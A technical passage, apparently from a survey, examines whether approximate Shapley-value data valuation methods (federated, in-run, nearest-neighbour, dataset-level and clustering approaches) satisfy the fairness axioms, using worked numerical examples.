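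3. **Split the test set.** Value the data on each half and on the whole test. The score must be a sum over test points, such as the number of correct answers. Do this once with the same random samples for all three valuations and once with new samples for each.
4. **Repeat with new seeds.** Run everything at least 20 times, including model training if it is random.
5. **Compare the gaps with the spread.** For each check, compute the average gap over the runs and the standard deviation between runs.

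If the gap averages zero but varies widely across runs, contributors may get unfair amounts in a single run, but more samples will help. An average gap clearly different from zero suggests a bias that more runs won't remove. To check for bias, we compare the average gap with its standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. With 50 pairs of duplicates, we expect two or three to exceed two standard errors by chance, so a single outlier is weak evidence of bias.

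The table shows the results this test would give in the four-point example. Permutation sampling and truncation each use 100 orders per run, and truncation has a tolerance of 5. Group testing, with exactly matched differences, uses 400 subsets, which requires training as many models as 100 complete orders. Each cell gives the average gap, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Check | Permutation sampling | Truncation | Group testing |
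|---|---|---|---|
| a minus its copy b | 0 (0.71) | 0 (0.71) | 0 (1.28) |
| Value of the null point d | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0.68) |
| a on the whole test minus a on the two topics, new samples | 0 (0.48) | 0.5 (0.47) | 0 (0.92) |
| The same, with shared samples | 0 (0) | 0.5 (0.11) | 0 (0) |

A single run with new samples can't show that truncation breaks additivity, because the gap of 0.5 is about as large as the spread between runs. After 20 runs, the standard error is about 0.1 and the gap is easy to see. Sharing the samples removes most of the noise, so one or two runs are usually enough.

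The results should also be in units that matter to the people using the values. At $100 per unit of utility, the standard deviation of 0.71 for the duplicates is $71, which may be too much for a data market.

### Bad valuations that pass

A scheme that gives every point zero passes all of these checks. It also satisfies the three approximate conditions of Zhou and colleagues with certainty if ε₂ is positive. Leave-one-out also gives every point zero whenever every point has a copy. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) gives an example in which only three training points had nonzero leave-one-out values, and copying the whole dataset reduced those to zero. An efficiency check would detect these all-zero valuations, as would checking whether removing high-valued points hurts the model more than removing random ones.

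An approximation can treat exact copies equally and still give inaccurate values. *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024) proves that its approximation satisfies symmetry and the null-player property exactly. The method saves time by leaving out terms for distant training points. With five neighbours and a cutoff after the 500 nearest points, its error bound is about 0.01 per value. In a dataset of 10,000 points with a total utility of 1, the average value is 0.0001, about a hundredth of that bound. The actual errors may be much smaller, but satisfying these two axioms doesn't guarantee that.

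The test also doesn't cover points that are similar but not identical, such as two paraphrases of the same article. Adding paraphrases to the test helps only if we know that they affect the model equally, which usually requires training many models. Consistent results across seeds don't rule out a violation either, because a method can be consistently biased, as Chen and Fan point out.

A proof of the axioms may also hold only for a particular utility or set of training points. *ZK-Value* (2026), which describes a system for verifying data values cryptographically, proves all four axioms for a utility that the system defines itself. *Local Shapley* proves symmetry, the null-player property and additivity within a restricted set of training points for each test point. A buyer paying for the accuracy of a different model, trained on all the data, needs to test the axioms with that model's score.

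Finally, a scheme can pass every check and still give values that depend heavily on choices made before the valuation starts. *The surprising amount of arbitrariness in Shapley-value data valuation* points out that many of these choices have little to do with the learning task. One such choice is how to handle missing entries in a table. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) compared 11 methods of filling them in with deleting the incomplete rows. Most of the 11 methods lowered the average value under truncated Monte Carlo and leave-one-out, but raised it under G-Shapley. Two duplicates could get equal values under each of these choices, even though the amount their owners receive changes with the choice.

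## Do values taken from a single training run treat equal data equally?

Values taken from a single training run can be very unequal for identical data, because a point or client gets credit only for the steps that use its data. Neural networks learn in many small steps, and each step usually uses only part of the data. Single-run methods add up how much each point or client improved the model in each step, which avoids retraining the model on other subsets. But if point a and its copy b are used in different steps, their values depend on chance.

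### Clients that miss a round

Federated learning trains a shared model on data that stays with separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or insurers. To reduce communication, a central server sends the current model to only a few randomly selected clients in each round. They train it further on their own data and send back their updated models, which the server averages to get the model for the next round.

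Ordinary Shapley values would require training with every subset of clients. *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning* (Wang, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) proposed the federated Shapley value, which uses only the updates the server already receives. Let U_t(S) be the improvement in the test score in round t if the server averages only the updates from S. A selected client's value for the round is its Shapley value in the game among the selected clients with U_t as the payoff, and every other client gets zero.

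The federated Shapley value is the sum of a client's Shapley values over all rounds. With three clients per round, the server has to test only seven averaged models each time. The values add up to the final model's total improvement and are additive across test scores. But two identical clients are guaranteed equal values only for rounds when the server selects both.

Fan, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning*, distributed images of handwritten digits among ten clients and gave two of them the same data. The server selected three clients per round for ten rounds, and they repeated the experiment 50 times. In 65% of the runs, one of the two clients with the same data received less than half the value of the other.

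Some of this gap comes from how often the server selects each client. It selects exactly one of the two in 47% of rounds, and over ten rounds it selects them equally often in only 18% of runs. Each client takes part three times on average, but in about a quarter of runs one takes part at least three more times than the other. If every selection added the same value, though, the lower value would be less than half of the higher one in only about 30% of runs. The rest of the gap probably comes from which rounds the clients take part in and which other clients join them, since early rounds usually improve a model more than late ones.

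Longer training reduces the gap relative to a client's average value. If every selection is worth the same, the standard deviation of the gap falls from 72% of that average after ten rounds to 23% after 100, but the absolute gap keeps growing.

The two clients' values are equal on average, but Fan and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the outcome fair when training happens only once. Unlike in permutation sampling, the randomness comes from the training run itself, so calculating each round's Shapley values exactly doesn't remove it. Training again with different selections would take as much computation as the first run and produce a different model.

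Wang, Rausch and colleagues regard the dependence on order as an advantage. Updates often shrink during federated training, so a client that joins late may actually influence the model less. This is a good reason for the values to differ if they are meant to describe what happened in the run, but a weaker reason to pay the clients differently, because the server chose which rounds each client joined.

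### Estimating what absent clients would have added

Fan and colleagues' solution is to estimate what each client would have contributed in the rounds it missed. They set up a matrix of the utilities U_t(S), with a row for each round t and a column for each subset S of clients. The server can calculate an entry only if it selected every client in S in that round. If it selects three of ten clients, it can calculate the entries for 7 of the 1,023 non-empty subsets.

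They fill in the other entries with low-rank matrix completion, a technique from recommender systems, which use it to predict how someone would rate films they haven't seen. It assumes that a short list of numbers for each round and another for each subset are enough to reproduce the whole matrix:

$$U_t(S)\approx w_t\cdot h_S$$

Here w_t is the list for round t, h_S is the list for subset S, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. After fitting the lists to the known entries, the method computes every client's Shapley value among all ten clients in every round. A client's completed federated Shapley value is the sum of its values over all rounds.

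The assumption is plausible because clients with similar data should have similar columns, and consecutive rounds should have similar rows. Fan and colleagues prove that for certain smooth loss functions, including that of regularised logistic regression, the lists need to grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Neural networks don't meet the conditions of the proof, but the full matrices they computed for two small networks were also close to low rank.

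The server also needs some information about every client, so each must take part in at least one round. The formal assumption is stronger and requires one round in which all the clients take part together. For ten clients, that round needs about as much communication as four ordinary ones. It provides the only known entry in 848 of the 1,023 columns, because those columns represent subsets of more than three clients. For each of these subsets, the method has to extrapolate the utility in every other round from that one entry. Identical clients get identical extrapolations, which helps symmetry, but the extrapolations may be inaccurate.

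To state a guarantee, Fan and colleagues define ε-Shapley fairness, which has three conditions:

- Symmetric clients get values that differ by at most ε.
- A null player gets a value of at most ε. (As printed, this allows large negative values, but their proof limits those too.)
- A client's value under the sum of two utilities differs from the sum of its separate values by at most ε.

These conditions include additivity and don't involve a probability, unlike those of Zhou and colleagues. The guarantee depends on δ, which we find by adding up the absolute errors in each column over all rounds and taking the largest total. By the theorem, the completed values are ε-Shapley-fair with ε = 4δ/N, where N is the number of clients. Additivity also requires the completion errors under the two separate utilities to add up to no more than δ.

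But the proof supports only ε = 4δ. Its last step drops a sum over subsets whose weights add up to N, which makes the stated tolerance ten times too small for ten clients. The formula for the difference between two Shapley values gives a tighter limit of 2δ for symmetry, which also doesn't shrink as more clients join. If the completion is perfect, δ is zero and identical clients get equal values. The server can't measure δ, because it never sees the missing entries.

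The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. On all four datasets that Fan and colleagues tested, the completed version usually gave the two identical clients more similar values. When they added different amounts of noise to the clients' data, it also ranked the clients more accurately. With 30% of clients selected per round, it took roughly three times as long to compute as the original federated Shapley value.

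The completed values add up to the improvement the rounds would have produced if the server had averaged every client's update each time, not to the actual model's improvement. Fan and colleagues leave out the efficiency axiom because they care only about relative contributions, but a buyer who pays for the actual improvement would have to rescale the values.

### One gradient step per point

One similar method for individual training points is Gradient Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou proposed alongside truncated Monte Carlo. It draws a random order of all the points, starts with random model parameters, and updates the model on one point at a time. Each point's contribution is the change in the test score right after its update. Each order therefore requires one pass through the data instead of training a new model for every point.

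Gradient Shapley averages over many such passes, so it isn't strictly a single-run method. Each of two duplicates is equally likely to come first, so the gap between their values shrinks as we add orders. In every pass, the contributions add up to the difference between the final and initial scores. But the model trained on a given set of points depends on their order, so the method doesn't estimate Shapley values for one fixed utility v(S). Ghorbani and Zou still got results similar to those of truncated Monte Carlo when they looked for wrong labels and valued patients' records.

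Wang and colleagues introduced In-Run Data Shapley, which uses only one training run, in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* for models that are too large to retrain. Such models usually learn from a small batch of examples in each step. The training program computes each example's gradient, which describes how changing each parameter would affect the loss on that example. It then moves the parameters a small distance in the direction that reduces the batch's total loss.

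The utility of a subset S of the batch is the reduction in validation loss if the step uses only the examples in S:

$$U_t(S)=\ell_{\text{val}}(w_t)-\ell_{\text{val}}\Big(w_t-\eta_t\sum_{i\in S}g_i\Big)$$

Here w_t stands for the model's parameters before step t, g_i for the gradient of example i, and η_t for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. (Wang and colleagues print the formula with the opposite sign, but treat positive values as helpful in their experiments.)

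A batch of 16 examples has 65,535 non-empty subsets, so testing them all at every step would be impractical. Because each step changes the model only slightly, Wang and colleagues use approximations that lead to simple formulas:

$$\text{First-order:}\quad \phi_i\approx\eta_t\,g_{\text{val}}\cdot g_i$$

$$\text{Second-order:}\quad \phi_i\approx\eta_t\,g_{\text{val}}\cdot g_i-\frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\,g_i^{\top}H\sum_{j\in B_t}g_j$$

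In these formulas, g_val is the gradient of the validation loss, B_t is the batch, and H is a matrix describing how g_val changes with the parameters. The first-order value is high if learning from the example also reduces the validation loss. The second-order formula adds the example's interaction with the rest of the batch, which usually lowers the value of an example with many copies in that batch.

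### Two copies in different batches

Suppose a model has one parameter, w, which starts at 0. The validation loss and the losses on two duplicates, a and b, are all ½(1 − w)². The learning rate is 0.5, which is unrealistically large but makes the differences easy to see.

| Use in training | Formula | a | b | Sum | Actual reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same step | First-order | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
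| Same step | Second-order | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a first, then b | First-order | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.469 |
| a first, then b | Second-order | 0.375 | 0.094 | 0.469 | 0.469 |

The second-order formula is exact here because the loss is quadratic. If a and its copy b are in the same batch, they get equal values. If a comes first, its value is four times that of b under either formula.

Giving a and b different values doesn't violate the symmetry axiom, because they are not symmetric under the method's utility. Wang and colleagues define a subset's utility for the whole run as the sum of its utilities in the separate steps. When a comes first, U({a}) is 0.375 and U({b}) is 0.094. The sum assigns one number to each subset, so its exact Shapley values satisfy all four axioms and add up to the run's total reduction in validation loss.

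The summed utility differs from the performance of a model trained on S alone. U({b}) is low because the step with b starts from a model that has already learned from a. Training only on b would reduce the loss by 0.375, the same as training only on a. If we retrained the model for every subset, a and b would be symmetric and get 0.234 each.

The same distinction applies to federated learning. The federated Shapley value satisfies symmetry if the utility counts clients only in the rounds they took part in, but violates it under the utility that Fan and colleagues use, which counts what every client would have added in every round.

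The first-order formula also makes most of the axioms redundant. Each example adds the same amount to a step whatever else is in the batch, so it is a dummy player in that step. The dummy-player property alone then determines the values, so leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value would give the same numbers for this utility. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is identical to TracIn-Ideal, an earlier measure of an example's influence. Both formulas are additive over validation examples, but their values add up to the actual reduction in loss only approximately.

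Wang and colleagues argue that a company usually wants to know what the data contributed to the model it deployed. Retraining-based measures average contributions over many models that nobody will use. *f-INE* (2025), a paper on estimating influence when training is random, also considers In-Run Data Shapley relevant for valuing data in a specific run. But a data market that pays for a record's quality, and not its position in the training order, needs a utility under which copies are symmetric.

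### Language models

Large language models often go through their training data only once, so a single training step determines the whole value of a document that appears once. With several passes, some of the chance variation in an example's value averages out.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, found that a document's influence depends heavily on its position in training. When they trained Pythia-410M, a small language model, on 1% of the Pile, data seen during a very short period at the start strongly influenced the final model. Data seen for a long time afterwards had little influence, which then rose gradually towards the end. They criticise influence functions, a common way to approximate leave-one-out, for giving duplicates the same score wherever they appear in training.

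The alternative measures an example's influence by removing it from the step that used it and continuing with all the later batches. Unlike In-Run Data Shapley, this accounts for how the example affects later learning. In the example where a comes before b, both copies get 0.094, because the remaining copy reduces the loss by the same amount whichever one we remove. The large gap between their in-run values therefore comes from crediting each copy only with its immediate effect. The alternative can still give copies different scores in other cases, and its scores needn't add up to the total improvement. Here they sum to 0.188, which differs from that total.

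In-Run Data Shapley is fast enough to use while training a language model. When Wang and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), the first-order version barely increased training time and the second-order version roughly doubled it. The method saves time by calculating the products of gradients from numbers that training already produces, without storing a separate gradient for each example. The average error in a step's utility was below 10% for the first-order approximation and below 4% for the second-order one.

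The values also contained useful information. Wang and colleagues reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer training steps by removing negatively valued data. They also asked GPT-4 to write new texts on topics similar to those of three training documents. When they used these texts as validation data, the original documents ranked about 142nd on average among some 320,000, compared with 292nd for influence functions. General web pages helped with mathematical text at the very beginning of training, but their value soon turned negative and then approached zero. Two identical web pages could therefore get values with opposite signs if training used them at different times.

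The formulas assume plain gradient descent, but Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer, which adjusts each step using gradients from earlier steps. In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derived a version for Adam that kept about 95% of normal training speed on GPT-2 Small. Within one Adam run, the new version's values had a correlation of over 0.99 with the measured effects of single steps, compared with 0.84 for the original formula.

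Ding and colleagues emphasise a much lower correlation of 0.11, which apparently comes from comparing separate runs with the two optimizers. They found a correlation of only 0.06 between the two optimizers' truncated Monte Carlo values. *Data Banzhaf* found almost no agreement between Shapley rankings from runs that differed only in their random seeds, so these figures don't show that the optimizer caused the low correlations.

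The Adam version may also break the null-player property. The printed formula credits each example with a full Adam step, including the momentum carried over from earlier batches. Taken literally, the formula would give an example with zero gradient a positive value whenever momentum alone reduced the validation loss. Subtracting the effect of a step with no new gradient would make that example's value zero.

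## What happens when a cheaper utility replaces the real one?

When a utility that takes less compute replaces the real one, the values can satisfy every axiom for the substitute and still reward useless data or treat equally useful data unequally. This is because points that are null or symmetric under one utility may not be under another. Single-run methods substitute per-step utilities, while other methods use a simpler model, count the records or train a network to predict the values.

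Suppose we replace the utility in the four-point example with the score of a small, quick model. The score rises by 6 if the data include a, b or both, by 3 if they include c, and by 1 if they include d, and these gains add up. The exact Shapley values for this score are 3 each for a, b and c, and 1 for d. They satisfy all four axioms, because d always adds 1 to this score and so is not null. Under the real utility d is null, yet its owner would collect a tenth of the payment. Sampling more orders would not correct this, since the values are already exact.

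*Fast-DataShapley* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the substitute is within ε of the real utility for every subset, no Shapley value changes by more than 2ε. The bound is 2ε because each marginal contribution is a difference between two utilities. But for 1,000 points with a total utility of 1, the average value is only 0.001. A substitute that is always within one percentage point of the real accuracy could still assign 0.02, twenty times the average, to a point whose real value is zero.

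### Nearest-neighbour values

The best-known substitute model is the K-nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a test point by a vote among the K most similar training points. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, showed how to compute its exact Shapley values for any K. For a single test point, the utility is

$$v(S)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{\min(K,|S|)}\mathbb{1}\left[y_k(S)=y_{\text{test}}\right]$$

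Here y_k(S) is the label of the k-th nearest point in S, and the bracketed term is 1 if that label is correct and 0 otherwise. The utility is therefore the number of correct votes divided by K.

To compute the values, we sort the n training points from nearest to farthest and let r_i be 1 if point i has the right label and 0 if not. We start with the farthest point and work inwards. If n is at least K,

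$$\phi_n=\frac{r_n}{n},\qquad \phi_i=\phi_{i+1}+\frac{r_i-r_{i+1}}{K}\cdot\frac{\min(K,i)}{i}$$

The second formula compares points i and i + 1, which are neighbors in the sorted list. If S contains at least K closer points, neither would get a vote. Otherwise, either one would take the same place in the vote, so adding i instead of i + 1 changes the utility by (r_i − r_{i+1})/K. The difference between the two Shapley values is this change times the weighted share of subsets with fewer than K closer points. Under the Shapley weights, the number of closer points in S is equally likely to be anything from 0 to i − 1, so that share is K/i, or 1 if i is at most K.

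Suppose K = 2, the test photo shows a dog, and there are five training photos. The calculation starts with photo 5, which gets 0. Photo 4 gets 0 + ½ × 2/4 = 0.25, and photo 3 gets 0.25 − ½ × 2/3 = −0.083. Photo 2 gets −0.083 + ½ = 0.417. Photo 1 has the same label as photo 2, so it also gets 0.417.

| Photo, nearest first | Label | Original utility | Corrected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | 0.417 | 0.367 |
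| 2 | dog | 0.417 | 0.367 |
| 3 | cat | −0.083 | −0.258 |
| 4 | dog | 0.250 | 0.200 |
| 5 | cat | 0 | −0.175 |
| Sum | | 1 | 0.5 |

The last column uses a correction from Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*. The original utility divides by K even when S has fewer than K points. If S is a single dog photo and K = 2, the classifier assigns probability 1 to the test photo being a dog, but the utility is only 0.5. Wang and Jia divide by the number of votes cast, and give the empty set the score of a random guess, which is 0.5 with two classes. The two utilities agree on every subset of two or more photos, yet photo 5 is null under the first and harmful under the second. The corrected utility was better at finding wrong labels on most of the datasets Wang and Jia tested.

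Jia and colleagues needed 203 seconds per test photo to value 10 million training photos. An approximation that looks up only the nearest photos and gives the rest a value of zero took 44 seconds. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (2023) presents a variant that runs in linear time. It also warns that each value can leak information about other people's data, because the value depends on the rest of the dataset.

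### When the real model is not a nearest-neighbour classifier

The recursion satisfies all four axioms for a nearest-neighbour classifier with the chosen K and distance measure. Jia and colleagues also propose using the values as a proxy for data values under other models, but it is much less certain that they satisfy the axioms for those models.

Additivity over test points still holds. Exact copies also get equal values, except when other points tie with them in distance, because they have the same label and the same distance to every test point. The values sum to the nearest-neighbour classifier's score, so efficiency fails unless the original model happens to have the same score.

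The null-player property can fail in both directions. An outlier that is farther from every test point than the rest of the training data has a nearest-neighbour value of at most 1/n per test point, which is close to zero. But the same outlier could tilt the straight boundary that logistic regression draws between the classes and change many predictions. In the other direction, a photo can contribute votes in the nearest-neighbour classifier even though it has no effect on the real model.

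Points that are symmetric under the substitute utility may also contribute differently to the real model. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their values don't distinguish between neighbouring points with the same label. Photos 1 and 2 get 0.417 each, even if a neural network learns far more from one of them.

The original nearest-neighbour utility can't represent complementary data. A correct vote in the combined set S ∪ T would also be correct in S or T alone, so v(S ∪ T) never exceeds v(S) + v(T). In the four-point example, a and c are worth 6 and 3 separately and 12 together. A nearest-neighbour utility that matched the separate scores would give the pair at most 9, and wouldn't capture why c has the highest value.

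The evidence for using the proxy is encouraging but thin. Jia and colleagues found that the values for logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour classifier were correlated on Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements. For neural networks, they suggest running the nearest-neighbour method on the network's internal features and choosing K so that the classifier mimics the network. On such features, a five-neighbour classifier was right 84% of the time on ImageNet, compared with 82% for logistic regression. But this result compares only models trained on the full dataset, while Shapley values depend on how models perform when trained on every subset. The features also stay fixed when we leave a point out, so a point gets no credit for helping the network learn them.

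### Dividing the utility equally

We can save even more computation by assuming that every point adds the same amount to any subset. Each point's Shapley value is then v(N)/n, and we need to train only one model, on all the data. In *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, their other paper from 2019, Jia and colleagues show that this approximates the real Shapley value if the learning algorithm is uniformly stable, as many regularised methods are. Uniform stability means that removing any one point from a training set of size m changes the loss on any test example by at most C/m, for some constant C.

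If the utility is the reduction in test loss, any two Shapley values then satisfy

$$|\phi_i-\phi_j|\le 2C\,\frac{1+\log(n-1)}{n-1}$$

Replacing i with j in a training set of size m removes one point and adds another, so the loss changes by at most 2C/m. Averaging this over all sizes from 1 to n − 1 gives the bound.

The bound approaches zero as the dataset grows, but the average value, v(N)/n, shrinks faster. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 records each add 1/8,000 to any training set, and the other 2,000 add nothing. The total utility is 1, and the stability condition holds with C = 1.25. Equal division gives every record 0.0001, so no value is off by more than 0.0001, and the square root of the sum of squared errors is 0.005. Yet the 2,000 useless records get a fifth of the utility, or $200,000 of a $1 million payment.

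The formal guarantee allows a much larger error than actually occurs here. Jia and colleagues guarantee a total error of at most ε if the bound above is less than ε/(2√n), which in this example requires ε to be at least 0.51. Assigning every record a value of zero would also meet that guarantee, with an error of 0.011. The guarantee is weak for stable algorithms in general because their total utility can't exceed about C(1 + log n), which keeps the values small compared with the guaranteed error.

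In a ridge regression on a diabetes dataset, stronger regularisation made the values more similar, as the theory predicts, until the model no longer fitted the data well. Jia and colleagues note that stability is difficult to prove for deep networks.

### Formulas for whole datasets

When owners contribute datasets of different sizes, an equal split ignores even the amount of data. Garrido-Lucero, Heymann and colleagues, in *DU-Shapley* (2024), propose the discrete uniform Shapley value, which relies on a regularity in the Shapley formula. If there are many owners, the number of records in a randomly drawn group of them is spread almost evenly between none and all. We can therefore draw records instead of owners:

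$$\psi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\left[v(R_k\cup D_i)-v(R_k)\right]$$

Here n is the number of owners, D_i is owner i's dataset, and R_k is a random sample of kμ records from all the other owners' data, where μ is the average size of their datasets. This requires computing about 2n utilities per owner instead of 2^n. It still uses the real utility, so a dataset that adds nothing to any training set gets a value of exactly zero.

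If all the owners' records come from the same distribution, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues simplify further by replacing v with a function w of the number of records. Once we know w, we don't need to train any more models, but the content of a dataset no longer affects its value.

Suppose nine owners have 100 useful records each and a tenth owner has 900 useless ones. Training on m useful records has a utility of m/(m + 1,000). The simplified formula uses the same function but counts every record in m, useful or not.

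| Method | Useless dataset | Each useful dataset | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 0 | 0.053 | 0.474 |
| Discrete uniform, real utility | 0 | 0.053 | 0.473 |
| Discrete uniform, counting records | 0.287 | 0.037 | 0.617 |

With the real utility, the approximation is very accurate here. When it only counts records, the useless dataset gets 46% of the total.

Counting records can also break symmetry. Garrido-Lucero and colleagues give an example in which a model works only if it has both record x and record y. One owner has x, another has y, and a third has two copies of y. The last two owners are symmetric and each have a Shapley value of 1/6, but a formula that counts records would assign the third owner a higher value than the second.

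The approximation's error bound also grows as the datasets vary more in size, and Garrido-Lucero and colleagues warn that the method may work poorly if some datasets are much larger than others. In a test with census data and ten owners, the mean squared error was 0.002, compared with 0.01 for permutation sampling with the same number of samples. An error of 0.002 still means that a typical value is off by about 0.045, which is almost half of the highest possible average, since ten values that sum to at most 1 average no more than 0.1.

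A count of records is the real utility for some buyers, such as a marketer who pays for each distinct customer contact. Luo, Pei and colleagues (2022) study this case in *On Shapley Value in Data Assemblage Under Independent Utility*. The utility is a sum over records, which makes exact Shapley values much faster to compute. Luo and colleagues prefer exact values because a sampling error of 0.1% of the revenue can exceed a small contributor's entire share.

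The asymptotic formula of Tamine and colleagues starts from the opposite assumption, that only the mix of the pooled data matters and not the amount. Doubling every dataset would leave the utility unchanged. For many owners, the approximation is

$$\phi_i\approx\frac{m_i}{\bar m}\,c_i\,\frac{H_{n-1}}{n},\qquad H_{n-1}=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac{1}{n-1}$$

where m_i is the number of records in owner i's dataset, m̄ is the average number, and c_i measures how the utility would change if the mix shifted slightly towards this dataset. If a large useless dataset dilutes the useful data, c_i is negative, and the penalty grows in proportion to the dataset's size. If the dataset shifts the mix only in ways that don't affect the utility, c_i is zero. But c_i is also zero for a good dataset whose mix matches everyone else's, so the formula can't tell the two apart.

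The formula isn't suitable for dividing a payment either. The owners' differences from the average mix, weighted by size, cancel out, so their approximate values sum to roughly zero instead of the full utility. The missing utility is in the error term, which is proportional to 1/n for each owner, just like an equal share. If c_i is not zero, the value is proportional to (log n)/n, so the relative error shrinks only in proportion to 1/log n, and squaring the number of owners only halves it. Tamine and colleagues use the formula as a benchmark for other estimators, and prove that the relative error of the discrete uniform Shapley value also approaches zero under their assumptions.

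### Networks that predict the values

Sun and colleagues train a neural network to predict Shapley values directly. Given a test image x and a label y, it outputs a value for every training point. The utility v_{x,y}(S) is the probability that a model trained on S assigns to that label. The training procedure repeatedly draws an image, a label and a subset, and adjusts the network to reduce

$$\Big(v_{x,y}(S)-v_{x,y}(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x,y)\Big)^2$$

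This is KernelSHAP's regression, applied to many test images at once. In practice the fit is imperfect, and the method enforces only efficiency, by adding the same amount to every value so that they sum to the correct total. As with the stratified estimates, this correction can give a useless point a nonzero value.

Whether the other axioms hold depends on how well the network fits. Each training point has its own output, and the training objective doesn't directly require a and its copy b to have equal outputs. Summing the predictions for several test images satisfies additivity by construction, but additivity can fail across labels. The probabilities of all the labels sum to 1 whatever the training data, so each training point's exact values must sum to zero over the labels. The network's predictions aren't constrained to do the same, although it would be easy to check whether they do.

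Sun and colleagues had no exact Shapley values to compare with, so they removed the 10% of training images with the highest values for a given test image, retrained the model and measured its loss on that image. A higher loss suggests that the method found the images that mattered. They used handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10).

| Method | Loss, digits | Loss, photos | Time, digits | Time, photos |
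|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Shapley | 0.50 | 1.14 | 15,731 s | 33,228 s |
| FreeShap, another fast method | 1.06 | 2.25 | 1,628 s | 3,173 s |
| Fast-DataShapley | 4.01 | 4.52 | 2,353 s | 4,324 s |
| Fast-DataShapley, ten epochs per model | 0.92 | 2.30 | 590 s | 1,120 s |
| Fast-DataShapley, one value per class | 5.16 | 6.87 | 183 s | 259 s |

Fast-DataShapley's large lead over Data Shapley is partly due to an uneven comparison. The older methods valued the training images once, for accuracy on the whole test set, while Fast-DataShapley valued them separately for each test image. Data Shapley could also have valued them for each test image without training more models. The version that gave all training images of a class the same value did best, which suggests that the test mainly measures whether a method identifies the right class and barely measures the accuracy of individual values.

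After training, the network estimates the value of each training point for a new test image in a single pass. But its outputs correspond to a fixed set of training points, so adding a contributor requires retraining. Sun and colleagues used only 100 training images because the computation needed to train the network rises steeply with the number of points it values.

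## What does clustering similar data do to the axioms?

If we value clusters of similar data and split each cluster's value equally, useless data can get a share of the payment and equally useful data can get different amounts. The values still sum to the full utility, and they are additive as long as the clusters stay the same. Clustering saves computation by reducing the number of players, but it keeps the real utility, unlike a nearest-neighbour proxy or a count of records.

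### How Cluster Shapley works

Ye and Yoganarasimhan developed Cluster Shapley for documents that an AI system summarises in response to a query. They reason that documents with similar content should add similar amounts to the summary, so testing them separately wastes computation. The method has five steps:

1. Retrieve the n documents most relevant to the query, and have a language model extract the relevant information from each.
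2. Convert each extract into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between two documents is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, so extracts that mean the same should have a distance near 0.
3. Group the documents into m clusters in which no two documents are further apart than a chosen limit, ε.
4. Join the documents in each cluster into one long document, and compute the exact Shapley values of the clusters. This takes 2^m − 1 summaries instead of 2^n − 1.
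5. Divide each cluster's value equally among its documents.

A smaller ε produces more clusters, which requires more computation but usually reduces the error. For a query about a wireless game controller's quality, an ε of 0.05 grouped eight Amazon reviews into six clusters, which cut the number of subsets from 255 to 63. One cluster contained two reviews that praised the low price and called the product great without giving details. Their exact Shapley values were 0.59 and 0.53, and Cluster Shapley gave each 0.58.

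DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, doesn't enforce the limit in step 3. It links any two documents within a set radius of each other, so a chain of close neighbours can end up in one cluster even if its ends are far apart. Ye and Yoganarasimhan start with a radius of ε and reduce it by 5% at a time until every pair in every cluster is within the limit. With ordinary DBSCAN and more than 60 subsets, Cluster Shapley did significantly worse than truncated Monte Carlo and KernelSHAP.

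### Four documents in different clusters

We can treat the four points in the running example as documents and cluster them in several ways:

| Clusters | a | b | c | d | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b}, {c, d} | 3.75 | 3.75 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.375 |
| {a}, {b, d}, {c} | 3.5 | 1.75 | 5 | 1.75 | 0.875 |
| {a, b}, {c}, {d} | 3.75 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Exact Shapley value | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

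In the first row, the cluster {a, b} adds 6 if it joins first and 9 if it joins second, so its value is 7.5. The cluster {c, d} adds 3 or 6, so its value is 4.5. The equal split then moves half of that from c to d. At $100 per unit of utility, the owner of d, the useless document, receives $225.

A null document gets zero only if its cluster has a value of zero. Extracting the relevant information first makes this more likely, because documents irrelevant to the query should have similar extracts and form their own cluster. But an embedding represents what a text is about, and a text can be on topic without being useful. For example, a review that reports how many hours a battery lasts might have a similar embedding to one that says only that battery life is important.

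The equal split also breaks the dummy-player property for documents that do contribute. If we add point e, which always raises the utility by 2, and cluster it with c, the cluster is worth 6.5 and each gets 3.25. Valued separately, e would get exactly 2.

In the second row, a gets twice as much as b, although they are symmetric. This can't happen to documents with identical embeddings, because the distance between them is zero, so DBSCAN always puts them in the same cluster. It can happen to two documents that have the same meaning but different wording, or that contain different information but improve the summary equally.

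Unrelated documents can also separate such a pair. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a and b are 0.18 apart. Elsewhere, three documents form a chain with links of 0.17 and ends 0.3 apart. The algorithm has to reduce the radius below 0.17 to break the chain, which also separates a and b, even though their distance is within ε.

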